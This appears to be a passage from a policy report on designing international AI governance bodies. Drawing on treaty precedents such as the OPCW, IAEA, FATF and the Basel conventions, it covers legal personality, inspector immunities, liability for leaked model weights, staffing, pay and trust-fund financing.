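Drafters can give a secretariat legal capacity in its host country while keeping it under UN authority. The secretariat of the UN convention on desertification works under the authority of the UN Secretary-General but is not fully part of any UN department. In 1998 the secretariat, the UN and Germany signed a headquarters agreement that lets the secretariat make contracts, own property and go to court in Germany.

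### Bodies founded without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the main international standards against money laundering. It has no founding treaty, and *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* traces it to a short paragraph in the declaration of the 1989 G7 summit in Paris. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), its members have agreed to work together "in the form of a task force". For three decades they renewed its mandate for a few years at a time, then made it open-ended from 2020.

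FATF's secretariat dates from 1992 and sits at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The OECD legally employs the staff, but FATF describes the secretariat as independent of the OECD. That is accurate for policy, because FATF's members adopt the work programme and budget by consensus and their President oversees the secretariat.

This has not stopped FATF from becoming powerful. It publishes assessments of its members and lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more cautious with customers from those countries. An AI body that only wrote testing standards and reviewed how governments applied them could work the same way. However, FATF's experts do not hold the sort of industrial secrets that compute inspectors would.

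The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, began in 2009 without legal personality. In January 2013 its members turned it into an association under Swiss law. Founders can create such an association by adopting written articles, without a treaty or ratification. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks, still houses the board's secretariat in Basel.

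A Swiss association can sign contracts, and its creditors can claim only its own assets unless the articles provide otherwise. But forming one does not oblige any other government to give the association's staff immunity. An inspector sent to a data centre in another country would have about as much legal protection as an ordinary business visitor. An association would suit a voluntary reporting desk that is meant to open quickly.

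| Arrangement | Example | Who makes contracts | Protection for staff abroad | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality by treaty | OPCW | The body itself | Strong, in states that joined the treaty | Slow |
| Acting through a UN host | Treaties run by UNEP | The UN | The UN's own immunities | Fairly quick |
| No personality, housed elsewhere | FATF | The host | Depends on the host | Quick |
| National association | Financial Stability Board | The association, or its host | None without further agreements | Quick |

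### The Global Mechanism's missing employer

A hosting arrangement can work for years before anyone discovers that it doesn't settle a basic question such as who employs the staff, as happened with the Global Mechanism.

The parties to the desertification convention set up the Global Mechanism to help channel money to poor countries affected by drought. The convention required their conference to find an organisation to house it, and they chose the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency in Rome. The memorandum that the two sides signed in 1999 gave the Mechanism a "separate identity" but also made it "an organic part of the structure of the Fund". It made the Mechanism fully accountable to the conference, while its head reported to IFAD's President.

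Ana Teresa Saez García joined the Mechanism in 2000 as a programme officer. In December 2005 its Managing Director told her that the conference had cut the Mechanism's budget for the next two years by 15% and that her post would end in March. She turned down a six-month consultancy and appealed. IFAD's internal appeals board unanimously recommended that she get her job back and receive her lost pay, but IFAD's President refused. She then took her case to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. In February 2010 it set aside the President's decision and awarded her damages.

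IFAD challenged the judgment at the International Court of Justice, arguing that it merely housed the Mechanism and had never employed her. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2867 of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* (2012). The Mechanism's lack of legal personality mattered in the case.

1. The tribunal can hear complaints only from staff of organisations that have accepted its jurisdiction. IFAD had accepted it, but the Mechanism and the conference had not. If the Mechanism had been Saez García's real employer, she would have had no case there.
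2. The Court therefore looked for evidence that the Mechanism could act as a legal person. The convention established the conference and its permanent secretariat as institutions and allowed both to make arrangements with others. It gave the Mechanism no such power, and neither did the memorandum.
3. Practice did not help IFAD either. While preparing its case, it had asked the Mechanism's head for a list of agreements that the Mechanism had signed, hoping to prove that it could sign them. The statement that IFAD submitted five months later contained no list.
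4. A body that cannot make contracts cannot employ anyone. The tribunal had already reasoned that a "separate identity" was not a separate legal personality, and that the Managing Director's decisions about staff were in law IFAD's decisions.
5. IFAD therefore had to answer for a dismissal that followed a budget cut by a conference it did not control.

IFAD lost partly because the Mechanism had no legal personality, but according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 1 February 2012* (2012), the result would have been the same even if the Mechanism had been a legal person. The job offer was on IFAD's letterhead, IFAD's personnel officers had signed the renewals, and IFAD's staff rules applied. So legal personality protects a host only if the hosted body signs the contracts in its own name.

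By the time the Court ruled, the conference had decided to move legal responsibility for the Mechanism from IFAD to the convention's secretariat.

The same dispute could arise in the invented example. Suppose the 15 compute parties cut their budget and the parent body, which legally employs the inspectors, has to dismiss three of them. If a tribunal awards damages, all 60 states pay for a decision that 15 of them made. The agreement between the two bodies should therefore name the employer and require the compute parties to reimburse the parent body for any such award.

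### Who pays when an organisation cannot

A separate legal person also has separate debts, which can leave its creditors unpaid. The International Tin Council, based in London, tried to keep the price of tin steady for 22 states and the European Economic Community. Its manager bought tin with borrowed money to support the price. In October 1985 the money ran out, and the Council owed banks and metal brokers several hundred million pounds.

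The creditors sued the member governments in the English courts. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the governments. A British order of 1972 had given the Council the legal capacities of a corporation, so the Council alone was party to its contracts. The judges found no rule of English or international law that made governments pay a separate organisation's debts just because they were members. The governments settled in 1990 for £182.5 million, without accepting liability.

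The UN's International Law Commission took a similar view in 2011. Under its articles on the subject, a member state is responsible for an organisation's wrongful act only in limited cases, for instance if the state has accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility.

Finance ministries have a good reason to give an AI body legal personality, because it would help protect governments from the body's debts. If the International Tin Council had not been a legal person, its creditors would have had a much better argument that the member governments were themselves parties to its contracts. Companies that deal with an AI body should be cautious, because they could win a claim and find that the body has no money to pay it. Suppliers have known about this risk since the Council defaulted in 1985, and the larger ones will ask for payment in advance or a guarantee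 from members.

### What an AI body must do in its own name

Testing frontier models takes a great deal of computing power, and evaluators will probably have to rent much of it. Several of the largest suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop models, so the body needs to sign the rental contracts itself and set conditions on who sees the tests. A host's purchasing office might not think to ask for such conditions. Suppliers also want customers they can sue, which the body's immunity would prevent. The usual solution is to agree on arbitration, in which both sides accept the ruling of a private panel.

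If the body has no legal personality, the host legally holds its files, including confidential model data, and a developer's confidentiality agreement must be with the host. Immunity for archives keeps out the host state's police, but it may not protect files held by a cloud provider in another country. Under a 2018 US law, American courts can order American providers to hand over data stored abroad. American legislation gives immunity to international organisations only if the United States takes part in them and the President has designated them. An AI body that the United States has not joined should therefore keep its most sensitive files on its own machines or encrypt them with keys that no provider holds.

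**The treaty itself should set out inspectors' immunities**, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because a headquarters agreement binds only the host state and inspectors work in all 15 countries. The immunities should also cover inspectors in their own countries. Without immunity, a developer might sue an inspector for stealing trade secrets, or a government might threaten to prosecute one of its own citizens. The treaty should also give the inspectorate an express right to claim compensation for harm to its staff. The Court's 1949 reasoning would probably imply this right, but stating it would spare inspectors the wait for an advisory opinion.

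Existing treaty bodies offer little guidance on how much an international AI body might owe for a leak. In 2007 the UN climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC) asked 55 organisations in the UN system about the legal protection of people who serve on bodies like those of the Kyoto Protocol. The organisations reported no claims against such bodies or their members, and none had bought insurance against such claims. But few treaty bodies hold anything as valuable as a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without having paid to develop it.

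Under the chemical weapons treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff disclose a company's secrets. The Director-General can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, lift their immunity. A special commission considers disputes between a government and the OPCW. The company cannot claim against the OPCW and depends on its own government choosing to help.

AI developers would probably resist such terms, and their governments might listen to them. Full liability is no more realistic, since one stolen model could cost more than many years of the inspectorate's budget. As a compromise, each government could compensate its own companies up to a fixed limit and then recover the money from a reserve that the 15 parties had paid into. A claims commission could settle the amounts in private, so that companies did not have to describe their secrets in open court.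 But compensation would not undo the harm if criminals used the stolen model. Inspectors should therefore avoid copying weights, which is easier if they only need to measure how much computing power a site has used.

### Which agreements need their own personality

The convention should give the parent body in the invented example legal personality, because the body will hold incident reports that could help an attacker. The clause adds almost no delay, since 60 parties have to ratify the convention anyway. The body can still buy payroll and office services from the UN or another host.

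Incident reporting does not need a separate legal person, because it is a chapter of the convention and has the same members. The model evaluation protocol can also use the parent body's legal personality. The protocol's 40 parties should have the right to tell the parent body which contracts to sign, and should cover any resulting claims so that the other 20 members do not pay for a failed test or a leaked result.

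The compute agreement is the only one of the three that should have its own legal personality, even if both the United States and China join the parent convention. Its inspectors run the largest legal risks, and a separate legal person would protect the funds of the 45 states that never accepted inspections from a ruinous claim. It would also make the inspectorate, rather than the parent, the legal holder of its files. The 15 parties already need a ratified treaty for the inspections, so adding a few paragraphs to create the legal person would take little extra work.

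A body can have its own legal personality and still share another organisation's office. WIPO hosts the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, which protects plant breeders' rights and is a legal person under its own convention. The parent body could host the compute inspectorate in the same way, and the inspectorate would sign every inspector's contract in its own name.

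| Agreement (invented) | Legal person | Who signs contracts | Who covers claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent convention, with incident reporting | Parent body | Head of the parent body | All 60 parties |
| Model evaluation | None of its own | Parent body, as the 40 parties instruct | The 40 parties |
| Compute verification | Its own inspectorate | Chief inspector | The 15 parties, up to a limit |

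The case for separate legal personality would be weaker if the compute parties expected only to check written declarations, with no visits and no access to company systems. A leak would then do less damage, and the parent's legal personality would be enough.

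## Staffing a shared secretariat

Once a body can sign employment contracts, its founders have to decide how many people it needs, who directs them and what they earn. The number of staff depends mostly on whether the body inspects anything.

### How many people the work takes

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 parties and no inspectors. Its secretariat is a support unit inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The unit began with three posts in 2006 and gained a fourth after a review conference in 2022. According to a UNODA job advert, *Political Affairs Officer (Temporary Job Opening), P3* (2026), the unit serves meetings, runs a website, circulates the information that governments submit each year and acts as a clearing house for assistance.

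| Body | Staff | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons support unit | 4 posts | None |
| Migratory species convention | About 20 posts (2010) | None |
| OPCW | 471 posts (2025) | 103 |
| IAEA | About 2,500 people | About 350 |

The figures for the chemical weapons organisation come from a draft budget by the OPCW (2024). The number of nuclear inspectors comes from a press article, heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

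An AI incident office would do much the same work as the biological weapons unit, but it would need more than four people to stay open around the clock. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five staff, allowing for leave.

Inspections take far more staff. The OPCW has 103 inspectors and about as many other staff in its verification and inspection programmes, who check declarations, plan missions or look after equipment. The rest of the organisation adds two or three people per inspector, including 44 in the office that protects its confidential information and its building. If the hypothetical compute inspectorate had 20 inspectors, it would need about 20 specialists to support them. The parent body could provide much of the remaining support through shared services, but not those specialists.

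### Appointing and dismissing the head

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of member states appoints the Director-General on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council. The term is four years, renewable once. The convention has no procedure for dismissing a Director-General, which became important in 2002 when member states voted to remove the one in office.

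José Bustani of Brazil, the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had begun his second term when the United States accused him of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003, a year after his successor took office, the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. It reasoned that international officials are not independent if governments can remove them at will.

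An AI treaty should therefore list the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, and have an independent panel establish the facts before members vote. Limiting the chief inspector to a single term of six or seven years would also help. Members could not reappoint a good inspector, but no inspector would have a reason to avoid offending governments in order to win a second term.

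If the UN hosts the secretariat, a UN official usually appoints its head. For example, the UN Secretary-General appoints the head of the climate secretariat after consulting the parties through their bureau. This arrangement makes it harder for a few angry governments to remove the head, but also harder for the members to replace a poor one.

### Who directs the specialists

OPCW inspectors work under the Director-General's supervision, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids staff to take instructions from any government. If governments could instruct inspectors directly, they would soon ask them to change reports. Member states instead control the inspectors' work by adopting the programme and choosing the Director-General. The 15 parties to the compute agreement would control their inspectors' work in the same way.

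The evaluation team is more difficult because it would sit in a joint secretariat. Its head could answer to the 40 parties on the test programme and to the parent's head on leave, conduct and expenses, much as the head of the dolphin agreement's secretariat once did. But whoever decides on contract renewals has influence beyond the formal reporting lines. An evaluator whose contract is about to expire may hesitate to report a result that would embarrass the parent's head. A panel that includes people chosen by the 40 parties should therefore decide on renewals.

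Donors can create a third line of authority. UNODA's *Political Affairs Officer* describes a post for managing donor-funded projects for the Biological Weapons Convention. The officer reports to a colleague in the support unit but also writes progress reports for the donor. That is reasonable for a training project, but if one government paid for an AI evaluator this way, other members would wonder whether she tested that country's models less strictly.

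### Whether staff serve one agreement or several

Specialists with several duties are easier to keep busy. The OPCW assigns some inspectorate staff to plan exercises and lead emergency missions, including investigations of alleged chemical attacks (OPCW, 2025). However, emergencies may take people away from routine inspections. In their budget decision, OPCW members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and said they expected enough inspectors to be in place to carry them out (OPCW, 2025).

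AI evaluators could also help investigate serious incidents, but assigning them with complete flexibility, as in the merged chemicals secretariat, would let incident work easily use up the evaluation budget. The 40 parties could allow each evaluator to be loaned for up to 30 days a year and charge any additional time to the incident budget.

Compute inspectors should not be on loan, because they would still know what they had seen in one company's data centre when they moved to a team that works with its competitors.

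### Whose employment rules apply

A host institution's staff come under the host's rules, as the Global Mechanism case showed. A body with legal personality can write its own rules and still use existing arrangements. The OPCW has its own staff regulations but follows UN pay rates and takes employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. According to the OPCW (2025), it also joined the UN pension fund in January 2025, after the firm that managed its previous fund left the business.

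Pensions affect who applies. The CTBTO, the body preparing for a ban on nuclear tests, explained in a paper that a pension based on salary and length of service suits employers who want people to stay, while a personal savings account suits those who expect high turnover. People who leave the UN pension fund within five years normally get back only their own contributions with interest, so an engineer on a three-year contract would lose the employer's share.

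Joining the UN system does not make hiring quick either. OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* listed an application deadline of 22 February 2026 and an expected start date of 17 August. If an AI body took six months to fill each evaluator post, the models an evaluator was hired to test could be out of date by the time they started.

In the invented example, the parent body would probably do best with its own staff rules, combined with the UN's pension and tribunal. It could then offer shorter contracts or different pay, which a UN host would find hard to allow.

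### The seven-year limit

The OPCW calls itself a non-career organisation. Most of its professional staff may serve no more than seven years in total, a limit that the OPCW (2003) traced to a 1999 staff regulation. Turnover brings in people with recent industry experience and gives more countries a chance to have their nationals appointed. But with this limit, a corps of 103 inspectors must replace about 15 people a year, even if nobody leaves early.

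OPCW members have made exceptions to the limit on staff tenure for more than a decade. Since 2014 they have let the organisation rehire former inspectors to keep expertise in verification (OPCW, 2022). In 2023 they acknowledged that the limit might be hampering the secretariat's work and allowed one-year extensions, up to three in a row, for at most ten people at a time (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 they agreed that up to 20 former staff could hold posts again, normally after three years away. Each person may return only once, and the OPCW will review the policy in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

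*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Susannah Gordon* (2024) presents New Zealand's case for the wider rehiring rule. Gordon, who had helped lead the members' discussions, thought careful rehiring could improve staff quality and the balance of nationalities and genders. Members have not measured how much expertise they lost, but they keep adding exceptions, which suggests the loss was not small.

The same limit would do less harm to AI evaluation, where seven-year-old knowledge of models is of little use and few engineers would stay that long. Inspectors, however, take years to learn how to search a site, question a reluctant manager and keep evidence intact, and these skills go out of date slowly. The compute parties could hire technical specialists on the same three-to-five-year contracts as evaluators and let team leaders stay for ten years or more.

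### Which inspectors a state will admit

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Director General sends a government the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can later withdraw its acceptance. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's board. The newer additional protocol treats an inspector as accepted unless the government objects within three months.

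In September 2023, Iran used the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group working there, according to the agency. Iran could still say that it admitted inspectors, but the agency had lost people who knew the sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments less freedom to reject inspectors. They have 30 days to object to names on the inspectors' list, and any inspector they don't object to in that time counts as accepted. Once the OPCW has notified a government of an inspection, that government can no longer ask for an accepted inspector to be removed from the team.

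The compute agreement should copy the chemical rule, but it should also prevent governments from refusing every inspector with a rare skill. Suppose that only three of the 20 hypothetical inspectors can identify the chips in a server and estimate their output. A government could accept the other 85% and still make the inspection almost useless. The parties could require each government to accept a minimum number of inspectors from every specialism. The United States and China would very likely refuse each other's nationals, so the inspectorate should also recruit specialists from several other countries.

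None of this helps if a government refuses to admit inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and the inspectors had to leave. The IAEA (2026) reported that its Director General insisted the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances.

### What the UN pays and what AI companies pay

The UN sets professional salaries by the Noblemaire principle, named after Georges Noblemaire, the French politician who chaired a League of Nations committee on staff in 1921. Under this principle, pay should be high enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid national civil service. The UN uses the American federal service for the comparison and aims to pay staff in New York 10% to 20% more than their counterparts in Washington, partly because many UN staff work far from home.

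This rule is sensible for hiring diplomats and lawyers, but it works badly for AI engineers because companies pay them more than even the American government can. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025.

The OPCW advertised an inspector's job at about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year, for someone with an advanced degree and at least five years of experience. Staff normally pay no national income tax on this salary, so for a fair comparison the table shows a single person's estimated after-tax pay at 2025 rates.

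| Job | Advertised pay per year | Approximate take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspector (2026) | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, top technical grade (2025) | £145,000 | $120,000 |
| Anthropic research engineer (2025) | From about $315,000, plus shares | $195,000, plus shares |

Technical jobs at the AI Security Institute, the British government's team for testing frontier models, started at £65,000. After tax, UN pay is already competitive with the institute's. AI companies pay nearly twice as much in salary, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary.

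Some people will accept lower pay for work they think is important. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left Google DeepMind to lead the institute's research. An international body could recruit a few people like him, but it would be unwise to rely on finding 20.

Senior posts may also be hard to fill. In 2026 the OPCW reopened applications for its head of verification, a post paying about $191,000 a year (*Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*). Few people have the right experience, so pay may not have been the reason for reopening it.

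### Paying more, borrowing staff or buying tests

The British institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay, and in some grades the allowance is about half the total. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which are outside the UN's pay system, compare their salaries with those of private firms as well as governments.

In the invented example, paying each of ten evaluators an extra $100,000 a year would cost the 40 parties $1 million a year, an average of $25,000 per party. That is affordable, though it would annoy lawyers and administrators who did not receive the allowance. The money must come from the common budget, because if one rich government or a developer paid the allowance, the evaluators would depend on that payer for much of their income.

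Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying their salary, costs the body much less, but it has a bad record in inspections. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons from 1991 relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq. The commission's successor employed its inspectors as UN staff. Secondment can also fill an office with people from rich countries. In the 1990s wealthy governments lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred officers for free, until developing countries objected and the General Assembly had the practice phased out.

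An AI body could still use seconded staff to write test methods or train its own employees. A developer's employee should not test her employer's models, and rival developers would object if she tested theirs. The compute inspectorate should have no seconded staff.

Short fixed-term contracts keep the staff's knowledge current, but an evaluator in her last year needs another job, and the most likely employers are the companies she has been testing. A one-year ban on joining them would reduce the temptation to go easy on them. The body would have to pay a good part of her salary during that year, or very few people would agree to the ban.

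The secretariat can avoid much of the hiring problem by contracting laboratories. The OPCW sends samples for off-site analysis to at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. Under the evaluation agreement, the secretariat could similarly contract national AI institutes, which already have equipment and staff. But only a few countries have a capable institute, and those countries tend to be allies or to have developers of their own. At least one of the two laboratories used in each evaluation should be outside the developer's home country, and the secretariat needs enough engineers to notice poor laboratory work.

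The most practical way to staff model evaluation seems to be to have national laboratories run most of the tests and a small, better-paid team in the secretariat design and check them. Inspections cannot rely as heavily on contractors, because inspectors need immunity and a duty of loyalty to the inspectorate alone.

### Protecting specialist posts

Members who accept a joint secretariat will want assurance that their specialists cannot be reassigned to general work. The OPCW's members authorise each post by unit and grade, and verification has its own budget chapter. Money with its own budget line can still be spent elsewhere. The same members noted that, in some past years, unspent money from the programme that helps countries use chemistry peacefully had gone to other programmes.

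A secretariat head who is short of funds can leave an evaluator's post vacant for a year and spend the salary elsewhere, without abolishing the post or asking anyone's permission. Ring-fenced posts, which the secretariat may fill only with the specified kind of specialist, therefore also need a rule about vacancies. The table shows one set of terms.

| Team (invented) | Posts | Who chooses the team's head | Who receives its findings | Protection for posts |
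|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 12 | Head of the parent body | All 60 parties | Five posts reserved for the night and day desk |
| Model evaluation | 16 | Head of the parent body, with the consent of the 40 parties | The 40 parties directly | Savings from vacancies stay in the evaluation budget |
| Compute verification | 40, including 20 inspectors | The 15 parties | The 15 parties directly | Separate staff, with a minimum number in each specialism |

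The evaluation team's separate reporting line would cover only its findings. The parent body's head could comment on a test report but not delay or edit it, and would still handle misconduct by evaluators, such as bullying or expenses fraud. If a post stayed empty for more than six months, the head of evaluation could hire a temporary specialist without the parent's permission. The parties would also need a list of vacancies at every meeting, because unfilled posts would reduce the team's capacity to test models, even if those posts were protected.

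## Raising the money: contributions and trust funds

The three invented teams have 68 posts between them, and salaries are due every month whether or not governments have paid. In a budget decision of the Rotterdam Convention (2025), the parties assumed that a mid-level official in Geneva would cost about $225,000 in 2026. At that rate, the 68 posts would cost about $15 million a year, excluding computing power and inspectors' travel.

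### Dividing the bill between members

Many treaty bodies set their members' contributions by starting from the scale that divides the UN budget among its members. The current version, the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. The Assembly starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and lowers the share of countries with heavy debt or low income per head. Each member owes between 0.001% and 22% of the budget, and the least developed countries owe at most 0.01% each. The United States owes the maximum 22%, China just over 20%, and Japan, the third-largest contributor, 6.93%.

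A treaty with fewer members has to rescale these rates to add up to 100%, by dividing each member's UN rate by the combined rate of all its members. Suppose the 15 parties to the invented compute agreement together hold 40% of the UN scale, and one of them holds 3%. That state pays 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, of the agreement's budget. On a budget of $20 million, it owes $1.5 million a year.

A ceiling can change this result a good deal. If one of the 15 parties holds 20% of the UN scale, it would owe half the budget under simple rescaling. A 22% ceiling limits it to $4.4 million, and the other 14 parties, which together also hold 20% of the UN scale, cover the remaining 78%. The state with 3% of the UN scale now pays 3/20 of that 78%, or 11.7% of the budget ($2.34 million). If the change pushes another party above 22%, the secretariat caps that party too and repeats the calculation.

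The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the Basel Convention, which the United States has not joined. A ceiling limits China's share of the assessed contributions to 22%, down from about 25%, and most other parties pay about 30% more than their UN rates. Brazil's UN rate is 1.411%, but its Basel rate is 1.837%. Its rate under the Cartagena Protocol, a sub-agreement on genetically modified organisms, is 2.164% (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025).

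The twenty countries on the September list together account for less than 18% of the UN scale of assessments. If they alone founded an AI body with a $20 million budget, Germany's share would be about 32%. With a 22% ceiling, Germany would pay $4.4 million and Canada about $3.3 million, roughly $400,000 more than Canada would pay without the ceiling. Kenya would owe about $47,000.

A ceiling on contributions makes a body less dependent on its largest contributor, but in a small group it means the others must each pay much more. The ceiling need not be 22%, since UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, has one of 25% in its constitution. The compute parties should set theirs at their first meeting, when they know who has joined.

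The floor matters much less. The Basel Convention follows the UN's minimum of 0.001%, so its smallest bills are about $54 a year. The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions use 0.01%, which gives minimum bills of $360 and $548. These sums hardly cover the cost of collecting them, but they give every party some stake in the budget. The European Union is not a UN member and so has no UN rate. It pays a flat 2.5% to each of the three conventions, and an AI convention that it joins would need a similar rule.

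### How a trust fund works

*Financial Rules* (2013), from the Secretariats of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, sets out the process for each treaty. The Basel rules work as follows.

1. The head of UNEP sets up the trust fund, and the convention's executive secretary manages it.
2. The executive secretary drafts a two-year budget in dollars and sends it to the parties at least 90 days before their conference.
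3. The conference adopts the budget by consensus. The executive secretary may then spend up to the approved amounts, but normally only if there is income to cover the commitment.
4. The secretariat tells parties by 15 October what they owe for the following year, and payment should arrive by 1 January.
5. The accounts go through the UN's internal and external audits. The conference receives an interim statement after the first year and audited accounts after the second.
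6. To close the fund, the conference gives UNEP's head at least six months' notice. Once the closing costs are paid, it consults UNEP's head and decides how to distribute the remaining money.

Two of these rules could cause trouble for an AI body. The consensus requirement lets one party hold up the whole budget, a risk that the IEA and WIPO rules described earlier would reduce. The executive secretary may also move up to 20% between the main budget lines unless the conference sets another limit. In a joint secretariat, the secretary could therefore move a fifth of the money for model evaluation to incident reporting without any decision by the 40 parties. They should set the limit at zero for transfers out of their own budget.

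The audit is less thorough than it sounds, at least for a small fund. UNEP sends the UN Board of Auditors one set of financial statements covering itself and its associated trust funds, and the Basel conference hears only of remarks relevant to it. An AI body with a few million dollars in such a fund could pay for a separate audit every few years.

The fund also contains a working capital reserve, which keeps the office running when cash is temporarily short. For 2026 and 2027 the three chemicals conventions set theirs at 15% of average annual spending, or $2.4 million in total, which would last less than eight weeks. China, the largest contributor, owes them about $3.2 million a year, so the reserve could not cover the gap if China paid a year late. A 15% reserve would have the same weakness in the compute agreement, because it would hold $3 million of the $20 million budget and the largest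 party might owe $4.4 million. The agreement's reserve should be at least as large as the biggest single contribution, and the parties could build it up over the first three or four years.

The Rotterdam Convention keeps a second reserve of about $334,000, equal to a year's pay for two officials whom the FAO provides free of charge. If the FAO withdrew them, the convention could pay for replacements while it looked for a permanent solution. An AI body that relied on a host government for some of its staff could easily keep a similar reserve.

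### The 13% charge and its exceptions

UNEP charges the three conventions 13% on top of their direct costs for programme support, which comes to $3.7 million over the two years for their core budgets. Some of that money returns to the conventions by paying for eight of the secretariat's posts.

The rate dates from 1980, and nearly every UN organisation once used it. Chernikov and Fernández Opazo (2025) found in *Review of the policies and practices for determining the rates* that practice now varies widely. Most of the organisations they studied try to recover the full cost of administering donors' projects, including a share of rent and computing. A few recover only the extra cost that each project causes. This cheaper method appeals to donors, but the inspectors warned that using it regularly can leave an organisation short of money for its core work.

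Donors have long complained about the charge, and by 2002 some were questioning even a 10% rate (Joint Inspection Unit, 2002). UNEP assumed support charges of 10% on earmarked money in its 2026–27 budget, so some donors probably pay less than the standard rate. A UNEP task force has been reviewing the method, and in May 2025 the chemicals conventions were still waiting for its results.

There are also exceptions for particular kinds of spending. The Basel conference asked its executive secretary to seek a waiver for money that pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel, so that the money would bring more of them. In 2001 UNEP charged the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund 13% of its personnel costs rather than 13% of all its spending.

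That last exception would suit model evaluation well. Suppose the 40 parties spend $5 million a year on staff and $8 million on rented computing power and laboratory contracts. A 13% charge would come to $1.69 million on all spending, but $650,000 on staff costs alone. The difference of $1.04 million is more than it would cost a host to process a few large invoices. The parties should settle this before they choose a host, because they will have little bargaining power afterwards.

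### Keeping different kinds of money apart

The Basel Convention's *Programme of Work* lists six trust funds for the chemicals conventions. Each treaty has a general fund, financed mainly by assessed contributions, and a separate fund for voluntary contributions. The table gives the approved figures for 2026 and 2027 combined, in millions of dollars.

| | Basel | Rotterdam | Stockholm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
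| Direct costs | 9.40 | 7.93 | 11.46 | 28.79 |
| Support charge (13%) | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 3.74 |
| Core budget | 10.62 | 8.96 | 12.95 | 32.53 |
| Additions to reserves | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Special payments by host countries | None | 1.84 | 2.03 | 3.87 |
| Assessed contributions | 10.65 | 7.19 | 10.96 | 28.80 |
| Voluntary money sought | 19.68 | 5.33 | 7.31 | 32.32 |

About three-quarters of the direct costs go on staff. Switzerland and Italy, which host the secretariat's offices, make special payments that cover a fifth of Rotterdam's core budget. Most importantly, the parties approved about as much work funded by voluntary contributions as by the core budget, without knowing whether the contributions would arrive.

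Poorer countries' attendance depends on that uncertain half, because the Basel rules put travel money in the voluntary fund, along with training and emergency help. Delegations have to ask for support at least three months before a meeting, and the least developed countries and small island states have priority. Four weeks before the meeting, the secretariat should notify any eligible countries it cannot sponsor and suggest they look for money elsewhere, though few ministries could find money for flights that quickly.

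An AI convention should pay for this travel from assessed contributions. If 25 of the 60 parties needed help and each trip cost $6,000, the travel would cost $150,000 per meeting, which is less than the cost of employing one official in Geneva for a year. Funding travel this way would also address Zambia's complaint about the UN's next AI dialogue.

In the invented example, the money could go into four funds.

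| Fund (invented) | Who pays | What it pays for | Who approves spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All 60 parties, by scale | Meetings, incident reporting, travel for poorer parties | All 60 parties |
| Evaluation | The 40 parties, by scale, with some company fees | Evaluators, laboratories, computing power | The 40 parties |
| Verification | The 15 parties, by scale | Inspectors and equipment | The 15 parties |
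| Access | Richer parties by scale, plus donors | Training and testing capacity in poorer countries | A separate committee |

The parties would still have to divide the shared overheads among the first three funds. The parties to the biodiversity treaties do this when they assign 15% of a common budget to the Cartagena Protocol, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

### The Multilateral Fund as a model for access

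The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a precedent for the access fund. It helps developing countries pay to phase out the chemicals the protocol covers, and it has its own committee and secretariat. Under the Basel Convention, by contrast, the executive secretary who serves the conference also manages the fund for training and technical help.

For an AI body, a separate committee would have two advantages. Developing countries want more than a promise of training that depends on donors' generosity, and seats on the committee would give them a say over the money. The committee would also keep grants, like other promotion work, separate from inspection and evaluation.

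The committee could use the double majority that the Montreal Protocol requires for faster cuts in chemicals, so that neither developing countries nor the rest could spend the fund over the other group's objections.

A separate secretariat makes sense only if the fund is large enough. Four officials at Geneva prices cost about $900,000 a year, which would take nearly half of a $2 million fund but only 3% of a $30 million one. The parties could start with a committee served by the parent body's staff and add a separate secretariat once annual spending passed an agreed level, perhaps $15 million.

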